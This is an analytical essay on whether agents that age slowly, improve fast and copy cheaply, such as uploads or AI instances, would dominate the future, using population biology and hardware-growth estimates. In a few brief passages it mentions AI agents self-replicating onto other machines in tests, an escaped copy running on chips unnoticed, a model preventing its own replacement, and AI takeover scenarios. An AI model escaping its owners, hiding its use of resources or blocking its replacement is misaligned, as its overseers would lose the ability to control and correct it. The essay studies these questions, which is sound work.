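# Would Fast-Reproducing, Fast-Improving Agents Come to Dominate the Long-Run Future?

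## The argument and what it would mean to dominate

A population that keeps growing faster than its neighbours will eventually outnumber them. Several writers on technology and the far future argue from this that if some group of agents ages slowly, improves quickly and can make new members with few resources, it will outgrow its rivals and end up shaping the future. An agent here is anything that pursues goals, including a person, but most of these writers focus on digital minds, which run as software and could be emulated human brains ("uploads") or artificial intelligences. The word "mind" here leaves open whether they are conscious.

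The intuition is easiest to see with people. Suppose one family in a town does not age, learns in a month what takes its neighbours ten years, and can have a fully trained adult child overnight for the price of a car. After a century, we would expect the family to own most of the shops. It is less obvious whether the family would also run the town council, or whether its hundred-thousandth member would still want what the founders wanted.

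Getting from the three traits to a future of the family's making takes further assumptions. In full, the argument has five premises:

1. Slow ageing, fast improvement and cheap copying raise a population's growth.
2. When resources are scarce, faster growth displaces rivals.
3. The winners pass on their traits and values to their successors.
4. No one else controls the winners' reproduction.
5. No rule or barrier stops the competition.

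Only premise 1 involves the three traits, so any of the other premises can fail even if the traits don't change. Farmed chickens multiply enormously, but farmers decide how many hatch. A strong enough government could similarly cap copying. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers what happens without such intervention and calls the result an "evolutionary future", in which competition between actors pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The definition doesn't specify whether such a future would be bad.

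### How growth turns into displacement

Premise 1 relies on fitness, the average number of successors an agent leaves per period, counting the agent itself if it survives. An agent that is certain to survive the year and has a one in ten chance of making a copy has a yearly fitness of 1.1. A population of *N* such agents grows to *N* × 1.1^*t* after *t* years. Its doubling time, the time it takes to double at its current growth rate, is ln 2 / ln 1.1, or a little over seven years. All three traits affect fitness. Slow ageing raises the chance that an agent survives the year, and copying that takes few resources raises the number of copies it makes. Improvement raises fitness after a delay, by making agents better at surviving and at getting the resources to make copies.

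Suppose one such agent starts among a million others whose fitness is 1.05. Each year the ratio of the faster group to the slower one is multiplied by 1.1/1.05, an increase of less than five per cent, and after about 297 years the groups are equal in number. A small advantage is therefore enough if it lasts. The slower group's share of the population falls to half over this period, but its own numbers grow almost two-million-fold.

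Outgrowing becomes displacement only when something runs short. Suppose there is room for a million agents and no more. Average fitness then has to fall to 1, since the total can no longer rise, and if the squeeze hits both groups in the same proportion, the slower group's fitness drops below 1 and its numbers shrink. The ratio moves at the same pace as before. What has changed is that one group's gain is now the other's loss. (The squeeze need not hit both groups equally, of course. It might fall hardest on whoever needs most to live, or on whoever came last to the land.)

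Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming. Farming produced more food per area of land than foraging, so farming societies could support larger populations and tended to win when they fought foragers over territory. Over thousands of years, the foragers migrated, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced, which is some evidence that nobody would have chosen this outcome.

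Some foragers took up farming, though, and their descendants persisted even as farming replaced foraging. A trait can therefore come to dominate a population without the descendants of those who first had it doing so.

### Selection and redesign

Selection is the change in a population's make-up that occurs because some types leave more successors than others. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for it, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) states them in a general form that does not depend on genes. Individuals must differ from one another (variation), later individuals must tend to resemble earlier ones (heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention), and different variants must spread at different rates. Without heredity, a successful agent's successors would be no more likely to succeed than any other agent's.

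Hendrycks defines heredity broadly enough to include designing a similar agent or imitating one, as well as exact copying. This makes the conditions easy to meet, but it also weakens the link between a trait and a lineage, as it did with the foragers. One of Hendrycks's own examples is the web browser. Google's Chrome spread so successfully that Microsoft, having lost with Internet Explorer, built its next browser on the same underlying technology, so Chrome's design became even more dominant than Google did.

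There is a second way for a population to change, and the Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematical description of evolution, separates it neatly from selection. Let *z* be any measurable trait, say willingness to work for low pay, and let *w* be fitness. Bars mark averages, and Δ marks change from one generation to the next:

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

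The covariance term measures selection, and it is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more successors. The other term adds up the differences between successors and the agents they came from. Random mutation tends to contribute little to this term in any one generation, because copying errors are mostly small and go in different directions. Directed redesign, the deliberate change of a successor by its maker, can make the term large and push the trait in one direction. The average trait can then shift in a single generation even if every type reproduces equally fast, or even if selection favors the opposite change.

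So to predict what a population that designs its successors will be like, one has to know who designs them and what the designers are trying to achieve, as well as who reproduces fastest. Selection still acts on the results, since only some designs will spread.

### Where the argument comes from

The argument has no single author. The five premises above combine ideas from several writers over about 140 years, and some of those writers would have rejected one premise or another.

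The first version of the argument appeared in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that Samuel Butler, later the author of the novel *Erewhon*, published under the name "Cellarius" in The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863. Butler contrasted the "gigantic strides" of machinery, from the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern*, with the slow progress of animals and plants, and concluded that people were building their own successors. He was describing the fast-improvement trait some eighty years before electronic computers existed. His view of reproduction was nearly the opposite of the later argument's. He allowed that machines might one day develop reproductive organs, but thought that for now they depended entirely on people to reproduce, and that their usefulness to people determined which of them survived, as natural selection does among animals. He still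 expected machines to gain supremacy, because each day more people spent their lives tending them. His remedy was to destroy every machine at once, though it is hard to tell how much of the letter he meant seriously.

The roboticist Hans Moravec added reproduction. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), he pointed out that people in space need massive machinery to imitate Earth's conditions, while robots do not. He thought that robot factories making more robots on the Moon or the asteroids would be a fast-growing investment. He came nearest to naming all three traits in *Mind Children* (1988), where he predicted that machines will eventually handle "their own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help" (quoted in the online collection *All quotes from Hans Moravec's* Mind Children). Maintenance is close to slow ageing, since a machine that can repair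 itself indefinitely should age little.

Five years later, *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) had a different emphasis. It described a solar system full of "Exes", former companies and former humans who have left the Earth and its laws behind and continually rebuild themselves. An Ex that falls behind its neighbours is likely to be eaten by another, which reorganises its matter and useful thoughts for its own purposes. Moravec expected Exes to propagate "less by reproduction than reconstruction", but he still thought Darwinian selection would ultimately decide which ones survive, because even a superintelligence foresees the future only dimly and those that guess badly will perish. If he is right, dominance depends mostly on improvement, and copying matters less than the argument supposes.

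Hanson (1994) added the economics in *If Uploads Come First*. Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and agrees to be copied whenever the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can even start life in debt for its own hardware. She keeps copying herself until wages fall to her minimum. A few such uploads are enough to push the whole profession's wage close to the lowest that any of them will accept, and a large fraction of contract lawyers are then copies of one person. Copies inherit values far more reliably than children do, so the values that spread are those of whoever would work for the least. Hanson's uploads come fairly close to a human group with all three traits. Backups allow near immortality for those who can pay, and uploads copy quickly. They can also run faster than a brain, though this doesn't mean that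 they improve faster.

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argued that a population of uploads could double in days or less, because a copy has no childhood. Even a civilisation expanding through space at the speed of light gains resources only polynomially (Bostrom gives the rate as about *t*²), while unchecked population grows exponentially, so average income falls toward subsistence. He used this to sketch futures in which competition eliminates consciousness or enjoyment, without claiming that they will happen. He argued that if evolution does tend that way, the only escape would be a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. Bostrom therefore wants people to be able to stop the competition, which would make the argument's premise that nothing stops it false.

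Hanson and Bostrom both also mention the Hutterites, a North American religious group that averaged about nine children per woman, as a real population with a mild form of fast reproduction. At that rate a group more than quadruples in a generation, provided the children survive and stay Hutterites. The requirement that they stay is the inheritance premise again. Uploads would meet it more easily than any religious group, at least at the moment of copying.

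### Four senses of dominance

To dominate is to have the largest share of something, and the argument is persuasive partly because it is so easy to switch from one kind of share to another. A population might be the most numerous. It might have the largest share of resources, such as land, energy, computing hardware and money. It might make most of the decisions that determine what happens to everyone, including who else may reproduce. Or its values might guide those decisions, whoever makes them. "Values" here has Hanson's broad meaning, which includes all preferences and desires as well as moral convictions.

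Fast reproduction most directly increases a group's numbers, and even its resources may not grow to match. Hanson expects uploads who copy themselves freely, because they like having copies around, to become more numerous for a while but eventually lose out in both wealth and population. Over the long run, selection favours whoever gets the best return on their spending, and a copy is one expense among others. A group's members can also grow richer while its share of total wealth shrinks. In Hanson's economy, this could happen to people who never copy themselves but own stakes in the firms that lend to uploads, and to their descendants.

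How much say a group gets from its numbers or wealth depends a good deal on law. If one person, one vote survived the arrival of uploads, a lawyer with a million copies would have a million votes, so Hanson thinks such institutions might need substantial modification. Moravec imagined the opposite arrangement for the Earth of the mid-21st century. Robots run all the productive industries and humans do no necessary work, but humans keep the vote and live off taxes on the robots, whose makers have built them to enjoy the role. This arrangement might not last, and Moravec himself had the voters protect it with laws written into the robots' software and, if necessary, with force. But it is a coherent scenario in which the most productive population in the world has no say over tax law.

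A lineage can also keep control of decisions while its values change. Assadi observes that competition may change what the competitors want, so if they later get the chance to stop and choose a future, they will choose with altered preferences. A family could control a town council for a thousand years and end up caring about nothing its founders cared about. Without the inheritance premise, we could at most conclude from the argument whose descendants will be in charge.

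### Bacteria and humans

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, can divide about every twenty minutes in warm, rich broth. At that rate, one cell would have about 5 × 10²¹ descendants after a day, and if each weighed about a trillionth of a gram, the colony would outweigh the Earth before the end of the second day. In a real flask, the food runs out within hours. A doubling time describes growth under given conditions, and using it as a forecast quickly gives absurd results.

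Bacteria vastly outnumber humans and have many times humanity's combined mass. They have also changed the planet more than any animal has, since photosynthetic bacteria first filled the air with oxygen. But shaping the future means choosing between possible futures as well as causing large changes, and bacteria can't choose because they have no way to compare one future with another.

Bacteria are an awkward case for the argument because they satisfy many of its premises. They need few resources to copy themselves, and they pass on their traits. They also adapt fast, as antibiotic resistance shows. For most of their history, nobody controlled their reproduction or stopped the competition. But two conditions for dominance seem to be missing. First, bacteria and large animals mostly live on different resources, so growth in one does not crowd out the other. The displacement premise should therefore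 apply only to rivals for the same scarce resource. Second, numbers and resources give control only to agents that can make plans and act on them. The five premises assume this ability, which is reasonable for uploads or advanced AI, but the ability does not come from reproduction.

Humans are the reverse case, improving quickly but reproducing slowly. A human pregnancy lasts nine months, and Hendrycks notes that a child then needs around twenty years of parenting and schooling before being able to contribute much. A tigress can bear several cubs after a pregnancy of three and a half months and is far stronger than a human, yet the survival of tigers now depends entirely on people. (Hendrycks also mentions gorillas, but they breed about as slowly as humans do, so they are a poor test of whether breeding speed matters.) Hendrycks attributes humans' advantage to intelligence, especially when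 people pool it through language and culture. Each generation starts from what earlier ones worked out.

A defender of the argument could reply that ideas were reproducing fast all along. Hendrycks makes the related point that units of culture can spread and evolve much faster than genes because they don't have to wait for anyone to be born. The reply has some merit because it preserves a role for selection, but it concerns the copying of what agents know rather than of the agents themselves. The agents who ended up making the decisions still reproduced slowly.

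Fast reproduction is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for control over decisions, since bacteria reproduce quickly without gaining it and humans have it despite reproducing slowly. It may still settle contests between populations of similar ability. Farmers, for example, won land from foragers, who were equally human, because there were more farmers. Humans stood apart from other large animals because they accumulated knowledge, but human biology is not well suited to this, since much of what people learn is lost when they die. Writing saves some of it, but in *Mind Children* Moravec still thought the loss severe: "Too many hard-earned aspects of our mental existence simply die with us."

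## What slow ageing adds

Death may waste knowledge, but it need not slow a population's growth much. The ecologist Lamont Cole showed this in 1954 by comparing an annual plant, which sets seed once and dies, with a perennial that sets seed every year for ever. If each plant has *B* offspring a year, and every offspring survives and can breed at age one, the annuals multiply by *B* each year. The perennials multiply by *B* + 1, because each parent also survives. *Between semelparity and iteroparity* (Hughes, 2017) quotes Cole's summary that, for an annual, becoming perennial would be "exactly equivalent to adding one individual to the average litter size".

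So an annual with eleven seeds keeps pace with an immortal that has ten, in the example from the textbook exercise *Life History Trade-Offs* (2020). If one more seed adds as much to population growth as eternal life, it is hard to see why most organisms survive to breed again. Biologists call this puzzle Cole's paradox. In *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals*, Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez (2026) found reports of breeding only once in a lifetime for about 5,000 of the million named animal species, or around 0.5 per cent.

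Charnov and Schaffer (1973), in *Life history consequences of natural selection*, resolved the paradox by dropping the assumption that all the young survive. Let *C* be the share of young that live to breed, and *P* the share of adults that live to breed again. The population then multiplies each year by

$$\lambda = CB + P$$

which is the average fitness of the previous section, split into offspring and survival. For an annual, *P* is 0. To keep up with a perennial, it needs *C* × *B*(annual) = *C* × *B*(perennial) + *P*, and dividing by *C* gives

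$$B_{\text{annual}} - B_{\text{perennial}} = \frac{P}{C}$$

A long adult life is a bigger advantage when fewer young survive. If all young and adults survive, an annual needs only one extra offspring to match a perennial, as Cole found. If one young plant in ten survives and adults never die, it needs ten extra. A perennial with ten seeds a year then doubles its numbers every year, while an annual with ten seeds only replaces itself. In an example from the course notes *Life history strategies*, 80 per cent of adults and one in a thousand young survive, and the annual needs 800 extra offspring.

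Slow ageing is also more valuable when growing up is slow. Blomquist (2007), in *Population Regulation and the Life History Studies of LaMont Cole*, points out that Cole himself thought the benefit of breeding repeatedly depended on the age of maturity. If everything again survives but the young take *a* years to start breeding, this year's immortal adults are last year's adults plus the young born *a* years ago, so λ^*a* = λ^(*a*−1) + *B*. A population of organisms that breed once at age *a* and then die grows according to λ^*a* = *B*. To match the immortals, these organisms need λ^(*a*−1) extra offspring. That is one if *a* is 1, but between 13 and 14 if the young take twenty years to mature and immortals have two a year.

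### Copies that start as adults

Neither of these reasons for valuing a long life applies to software. A copy of a digital mind is an adult at once, and almost every copy survives its first moments if there is hardware to run it. The arithmetic is therefore the same as for Cole's plants. If each mind makes ten copies per period, never dying raises the population's growth factor from 10 to 11 per period and shortens the doubling time from 0.30 to 0.29 of a period.

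Even this overstates the benefit, because it compares immortals with agents that die after a single period. Suppose copying takes an hour and an agent lasts a year on average before something destroys it. Its chance of surviving any given hour is already about 0.9999, so immortality would raise its hourly fitness only from 10.9999 to 11.

Slow copiers are different. The agent in the previous section with a yearly fitness of 1.1 owed 1 to its own survival and only 0.1 to copying, so a population of such agents would soon disappear if they died after a year. The traits in the argument therefore partly substitute for one another, and an agent that copies itself fast enough gains little by also living for ever. (A little can still be enough. A group that multiplies by 11 gains on a group that multiplies by 10 at every step, but it would gain just as much by making an eleventh copy.)

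All of this assumes the population has room to grow. In a fast-growing population, an early offspring counts for more than a late one because it starts breeding sooner, which is why the later years of a long life add so little. When numbers are steady, early and late offspring count equally. Young (1990), in *Evolution of semelparity in Mount Kenya lobelias*, studied a case where this matters. Two giant lobelia species on the mountain take 40 to 60 years to reach flowering size. *Lobelia telekii* then puts everything into a single flower spike, 129 cm long on average, and dies. *Lobelia keniensis* produces a spike of about 54 cm and lives to flower again.

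Young followed marked plants for eight years. At a wetter site, 98.8 per cent of adult *L. keniensis* survived each year, and plants flowered every 7.2 years on average. A plant therefore had about a 92 per cent chance of surviving to its next flowering, and by Young's formula for a steady population whose plants do not age, it could expect to flower twelve times. At a drier site, annual survival was 98.4 per cent and the average wait was 13.9 years, so a plant had an 80 per cent chance of reaching its next flowering and could expect to flower five times. To leave more offspring than *L. keniensis*, a plant that flowered once and died would need more than twelve times as many seeds per flowering at the wetter site, but only more than five times as many at the drier one. Consistent with this, *L. telekii*, which flowers once and dies, grows on the drier slopes.

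So survival is worth five or twelve whole flowerings to a lobelia on a crowded mountain, but one extra copy in eleven to software with room to spread. If digital minds ever fill the hardware available to them, survival will be worth more to them too.

They may also have to give up less reproduction to live long. Organisms have to divide their energy between breeding and repair, and *Life History Trade-Offs* models this by multiplying an adult's survival by 1 − *E*^*z*, where *E* is the share of effort spent on breeding and a higher *z* means that breeding reduces survival less. If a plant has a 50 per cent chance of surviving without breeding, putting nine-tenths of its effort into seed lowers that chance to under 10 per cent when *z* is 2, but only to 44 per cent when *z* is 20. Software should have a high *z*, since keeping a backup uses a little storage and hardly reduces the number of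 copies that can run.

### The Imperium and the Horde

Not ageing might even be a disadvantage. The blog essay *Second-order selection against the immortal* imagines a pill that makes people immortal. Those who take it form the Immortal Imperium, and those who go on ageing and dying form the Horde of Death. The Imperium's genes have a perfect survival rate, but the essay predicts that the immortals will stop having children to avoid overcrowding, and so will stop evolving. The Horde produces a new generation every thirty years or so, each with new genetic variants, some of them better suited to a changed world. Eventually the Horde should be so much better adapted that it wins.

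The Horde's advantage comes from second-order selection, which is selection for the ability to improve rather than for present fitness. A lineage that is less fit now can overtake a fitter one if it finds improvements sooner.

Several commenters on the essay thought the Imperium lost only because the author had stopped it breeding. Restraint works only if everyone practises it, since any immortals who keep having children will soon outnumber those who don't. One commenter imagined immortals who have a child every five years from the age of 20 until an accident kills them after about a thousand years. Each would have about 200 children, compared with perhaps ten for a mortal.

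This reply is right, though not quite for the obvious reason. Suppose, for simplicity, that people need no partner and all their children survive. A population of mortals who each have ten children, one every five years from age 20, grows by about 6.5 per cent a year. A population of immortals who each have 200 children at the same intervals grows by about 6.7 per cent. As in Cole's result, the extra children add almost nothing to the growth rate because they are born late. When an immortal has her eleventh child, at 70, the population is already about 25 times larger than when she had her first.

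An immortal's 200 children matter much more in a full world. If crowding kills all but one child in 200, whoever the parents are, the immortals just replace themselves. The mortals leave only one surviving child for every 20 adults, so the Horde is nearly gone within two generations.

The essay's author answered that a population in which people have children at age 10,000 still has a much longer average generation than the Horde, and so adapts more slowly, but conceded that this fails if immortals have their children young and then stop. Another commenter argued that if young immortals can outcompete old ones, the Imperium adapts as fast as the Horde. The Horde seems most likely to win in a world that changes quickly, where the two populations compete for resources but don't interbreed. Even there, the mortals' faster adaptation would have to outweigh the immortals' much larger families,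 which would be difficult.

A mathematical model in Zeineddine and Jansen's *To Age, to Die* (2009) supports the Horde's side of the case. In the model, traits evolve faster in populations closer to breeding once and dying, which gives those populations a fitness advantage that must be balanced against survival and the number of offspring. According to Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez's summary, the advantage appears when conditions change rapidly in one direction. Conditions that only fluctuate can favour long life instead. If no young survive one bad year, annuals go extinct however many seeds they set, while perennials can breed again.

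### Winners that started out behind

The essay's main evidence for second-order selection comes from bacteria. Since 1988 Richard Lenski and colleagues have been growing twelve populations of *E. coli*, all descended from one strain, and regularly freezing samples. *Second-Order Selection for Evolvability in a Large Escherichia coli Population* describes how Woods, Barrick and colleagues revived a frozen sample of one population and picked out four genetically distinct clones. They knew the population's later history, so they could choose two clones with mutations that would take over (the "eventual winners") and two with mutations that would die out (the "eventual losers").

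When Woods and colleagues competed the clones against each other, the eventual losers were significantly fitter, so a forecast based on growth rates at that point would have been wrong. They then restarted evolution many times from these clones to test whether the winners had just been lucky. They concluded that the winners had probably prevailed because they had more potential for further adaptation.

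National Geographic's *Replaying evolution reveals the benefits of being slow and steady* gives the genetic explanation. The losers gained an early advantage from a mutation in *topA*, a gene that affects how the cell packs its DNA, but the mutation also cancelled the benefit of a later mutation in another gene, *spoT*. The winners had a different version of *topA*, and for them the *spoT* mutation was a large improvement.

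Massimo Pigliucci, a biologist who was not involved in the experiment, told Science News that there were few such examples but that this one was "spectacular" (*In evolution, last really can be first*). The review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a newer example, a 2025 experiment in which Barnett and colleagues forced populations of another bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, to switch back and forth between two ways of life. One lineage evolved a short repeated stretch of DNA that mutates very easily and works as a switch, so its descendants could change repeatedly. Researchers still dispute how far selection shapes the process of evolution itself in this way, as *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* notes for mutation rates.

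The *E. coli* result is good evidence that a lineage with more room to improve can beat a fitter rival, but it is weak evidence for the Imperium. The winners and losers didn't differ in how long they lived, so we can't learn from the experiment whether dying helps a lineage improve.

The bacteria were also strictly asexual, so a losing lineage had no way to acquire the winners' version of *topA*. One commenter on the essay suggested that immortals with good enough genetic engineering could copy the Horde's best mutations. Digital minds would routinely improve this way, without anyone having to die, because a programmer can edit a running system, or try a change on a copy and keep the original.

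### Goals that outlast generations

Slow ageing may support the argument more through inheritance than through growth. Assadi observes that a major reason human societies change their values is that people die and their successors disagree with them. If medicine ever ended ageing, leaders could avoid this turnover by staying in office. A civilisation could also avoid it by giving its most important decisions and the enforcement of its laws to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Assadi defines AGI as AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people can.

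AGI systems would have no natural lifespan, and they could preserve their goals in more detail than any book or constitution can, since writing always loses some detail. One tool for this is digital error correction, which in its simplest version stores every bit three times and uses the majority value. If each copy has a one in a million chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about three times in a trillion. Regular checks keep errors from building up. If a system's goals drifted anyway, its operators might be able to reset it to an earlier state.

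Error correction protects a file against accidental damage, but not against changes that a system makes as it learns, which the computer will store just as accurately. Resetting the system to an earlier state would undo those changes, along with everything else it had learnt since then, unless someone could separate its goals from its knowledge. Someone also has to decide whether a change is drift. A system that has come to care about animals after reading a great deal about them might have been corrupted, or it might have noticed something its makers had missed.

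Keeping old goals can also be a disadvantage. *Second-order selection against the immortal* raises the concern that immortals would find each new thing the Horde invented disgusting and immoral, and so fall behind. The supporting evidence is thin, as the paper more or less acknowledges. Part of it is a study of tennis, which found that older players had trouble adapting to the style of play that composite rackets made possible. Still, two of the three traits are in tension, because an agent that improves quickly is changing quickly, and it takes extra work to keep its goals the same as it changes.

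An agent can last forever without becoming dominant. An immortal that never copies itself may keep its goals for a million years while its share of the population falls towards zero. In Assadi's scenario, lasting goals matter because the AGIs that hold them already make the decisions and enforce the rules. Not ageing would help such a group stay in power, but the group would first have to gain power some other way.

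### Software that goes out of date

Present AI systems resemble unageing agents in one respect. A model such as GPT-4 is a file of numbers, and a faithful copy will work as well in a century as it does today, given a machine that can run it. Yet OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT at the end of April 2025, about two years after releasing it in March 2023.

Newer models replaced GPT-4 because they were better or cheaper to run, not because anything in its file had decayed. The same happens to any model whose rivals keep improving, so the older a model is, the more likely its owner is to switch it off. To a demographer this looks very much like ageing, which usually shows up as a risk of death that rises with age. The formula λ = *CB* + *P* gives the same result whether *P* falls because a body wears out or because something better comes along.

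Retirement, unlike death, can be reversed. If someone has kept the file, a retired model can go back to work after any number of years. But while it is only stored on a disk, it makes no copies and no decisions, so this kind of immortality does not help it become dominant.

A lineage of models may still last, but its models will resemble each other only as far as their engineers want. A developer's next model usually resembles its last one because the same people build it with much the same methods and data, but they may train it from scratch and aim for different behaviour. Assadi's reasons for expecting goals to persist don't carry over to this kind of directed redesign, because error correction keeps a model consistent with its own earlier states but doesn't make the next model consistent with it.

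The company may be the most durable of the three, because it keeps its customers, computers and income when it replaces its models. Microsoft, for example, has outlasted Internet Explorer, and Moravec expected his Exes to last in much the same way. If companies last longest, the unageing agent in today's AI industry is an organisation of people, who age and can change its goals.

This could change if progress slows. Assadi suggests that technology may eventually stagnate, and that whatever is advantageous then could remain so indefinitely. A model that nobody could improve on would not become obsolete, so its lack of ageing would become an advantage. While better models keep arriving, a model is likely to last only if its owners keep it running for some other reason, or if it has gained enough control over its own replacement to prevent it.

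## What cheap copying adds

An owner who keeps a model running can also run more copies of it, and copying increases a population more directly than slow ageing does. The effect of copying on the population's share of the total depends on the difference between its growth rate and everyone else's.

Suppose two groups start with *N*₁ and *N*₂ members and grow continuously at rates *g*₁ and *g*₂. After *t* years, the ratio between them is

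$$\frac{N_1}{N_2}\,e^{(g_1-g_2)\,t}$$

Only the difference between the growth rates matters. If the groups start equal in size, and one grows by 2 per cent a year and the other by 1 per cent, the faster-growing group makes up 73 per cent of the total after a century and more than 99 per cent after five.

The gap between people and AI could be much wider. There are about 8.2 billion people, and their number grows by roughly 0.8 per cent a year. Suppose there are also a million instances of some AI system (an instance is one running copy, as distinct from the stored file it runs from) and that their number doubles every year. The instances have to make up a factor of 8,200, which takes

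$$t = \frac{\ln 8{,}200}{\ln 2 - \ln 1.008} \approx 13 \text{ years}$$

If they double every five years instead, ln 2 becomes (ln 2)/5 and the wait is about 69 years. Both doubling times are assumptions, not measurements or forecasts.

With yearly doubling, starting from a thousand instances instead of a million delays the crossing by only ten years. The instances' share of the combined population also rises abruptly. Starting from a million, they make up 1 per cent after six and a half years, 10 per cent after ten and 90 per cent after a little over sixteen. After six years there would be 64 million instances, but they would still be less than 1 per cent of the total, and an observer might reasonably conclude that they were unimportant.

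The calculation also counts each instance as one person, which could be too high or too low. An instance that answers one question and stops barely competes with anyone, while one that works day and night at ten times human speed should count for more than one person.

### Copying a file and running an instance

Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, because even a very large one fits on a few disks. Running it is expensive, since each instance needs chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars apiece and electricity for as long as it runs. The number of running instances can therefore grow only as fast as the hardware, except where engineers fit more instances onto the same chips.

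This also applies to a system that makes its own copies. AI agents have already copied themselves onto other machines in controlled tests. But a copy that escaped its owner would still have to run on someone's chips, either paying for them or using them unnoticed.

So the relevant doubling time is that of hardware. According to *AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

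Those figures are for new chips, but instances can run on old ones too, so the total stock matters more. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported the size of the stock in January 2026 (the H100 is an Nvidia processor used as the unit of comparison). Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which is a rate of doubling about every seven and a half months. An Epoch AI estimate from early 2026 puts average growth from 2022 at about 3.3-fold a year. The stock can't keep growing faster than sales for ever, because it is the sum of past sales minus the chips owners have thrown away. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock should eventually grow at about the same rate.

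Either way, hardware is currently growing faster than the instances in the 13-year example, and the number of agents it can run may be growing faster still. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Its measure of capacity includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. The number of agents may have risen by less than 4.6-fold, because developers can also use the extra capacity to run larger models or let each agent think for longer.

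It is unclear how long this growth can last. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor together, rather than the processors' own silicon. Power is also a constraint, since the stock of chips in January 2026 needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice the consumption of New York City according to The Decoder. Doubling every year for 13 years would multiply the number of instances about 8,000-fold, which would require much more efficient chips or many more power stations. The 13-year example extends the trend far beyond the few years of available data, and physical limits could end it sooner.

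Much of the hardware also belongs to a few owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The growth-share arithmetic applies to companies too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, reaching the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips, or roughly a ninth of the world's stock. If OpenAI kept quadrupling while the world's total kept tripling, it would have half of the total in a little over five years. That would require more than a thousand times the hardware it had in 2025, which is a good reason to doubt that these growth rates would hold.

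### The Duplicator and the country of geniuses

In *The Duplicator*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky asks what would happen if people could copy themselves. A person walks into the Duplicator, a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, and two identical people walk out. Karnofsky assumes that the copy is an adult with all the original's skills and memories, or with those the original had at some earlier date. He also assumes people can make any number of copies, each at a noticeable cost.

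The machine would immediately relieve shortages of particular people. Copies of a chief executive could work at every level of the company, and copies of a leading biologist could pursue all the ideas she has no time for. But Karnofsky expects a larger effect from a feedback loop. People have ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people, who have more ideas. He thinks this loop operated for much of history and made economic growth accelerate, although he notes that economists dispute the historical evidence. The loop stopped when people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. The Duplicator would restart it, because adding an adult would no longer take twenty years of parenting.

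In Karnofsky's numerical example, 100 people each produce one unit of output in the first year. Every ten units are enough to make one duplicate of a person, and the 100 people also have five ideas, each of which raises productivity by 1 per cent. The second year therefore begins with 110 people who produce 1.05 units each. If ideas keep pace with population, the population first doubles in a little over six years. The second doubling takes about four years, the third less than three and the fourth less than two. By the seventeenth year, the population is more than doubling annually.

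The 13-year calculation held growth rates fixed, so it would underestimate how quickly a population with such a loop gains share. The loop accelerates only if the population grows at least as fast as new ideas get harder to find, and it has to stop when materials or energy run out. Karnofsky thinks the world economy could double every year or even every month before then. The possible results he mentions include an end to scarcity and a race between people to take over the population by copying themselves.

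Since anyone can use the Duplicator, it doesn't by itself give any group an advantage. Most of the population would come to be copies of the people who were most willing to make copies and most able to pay for them. An AI system, by contrast, would give its developer an advantage if no other developer had it.

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky estimates how many copies such a developer could run. He supposes that around 2036 someone trains an AI system that can do more or less any intellectual task a person could do remotely. Training takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second. The developer can then run copies on the computers that trained the system. The amount of computation used for training would run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, or several hundred million copies for about a year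 each. That workforce would be 5 to 10 per cent as large as the world's working-age population.

The result depends entirely on how many operations training takes relative to running a copy. If running a copy took ten times as many operations, there would be about 30 million copies instead of 300 million. Karnofsky adapted his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, choosing values that fit an early arrival. He says her central assumptions would imply more copies, but at a later date.

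Doing 10³⁰ operations in a year would take more than 30 million H100s running constantly at full speed, since each can do about 10¹⁵ a second at the precision commonly used for AI. That is about twice the world's entire stock in January 2026. A single developer would need much more hardware than any has now, but not an absurd amount given how fast the stock is growing. If the number of instances started at 300 million rather than a million and doubled every year, they would outnumber humans in about five years instead of 13.

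Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses similar reasoning in *The Adolescence of Technology* for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. He too assumes that the computers that trained the model can run it. He expects computing clusters of the size projected for around 2027 to support millions of instances, each reading and acting at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. He thinks such a model could be one or two years away, but could also take considerably longer.

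Amodei's figure of millions of instances and Karnofsky's of hundreds of millions are closer than they look, because three million instances at a hundred times human speed would do as much thinking in a year as 300 million at human speed. The faster instances might get less done, though, because, as Amodei notes, they may have to wait for the physical world or for slower software.

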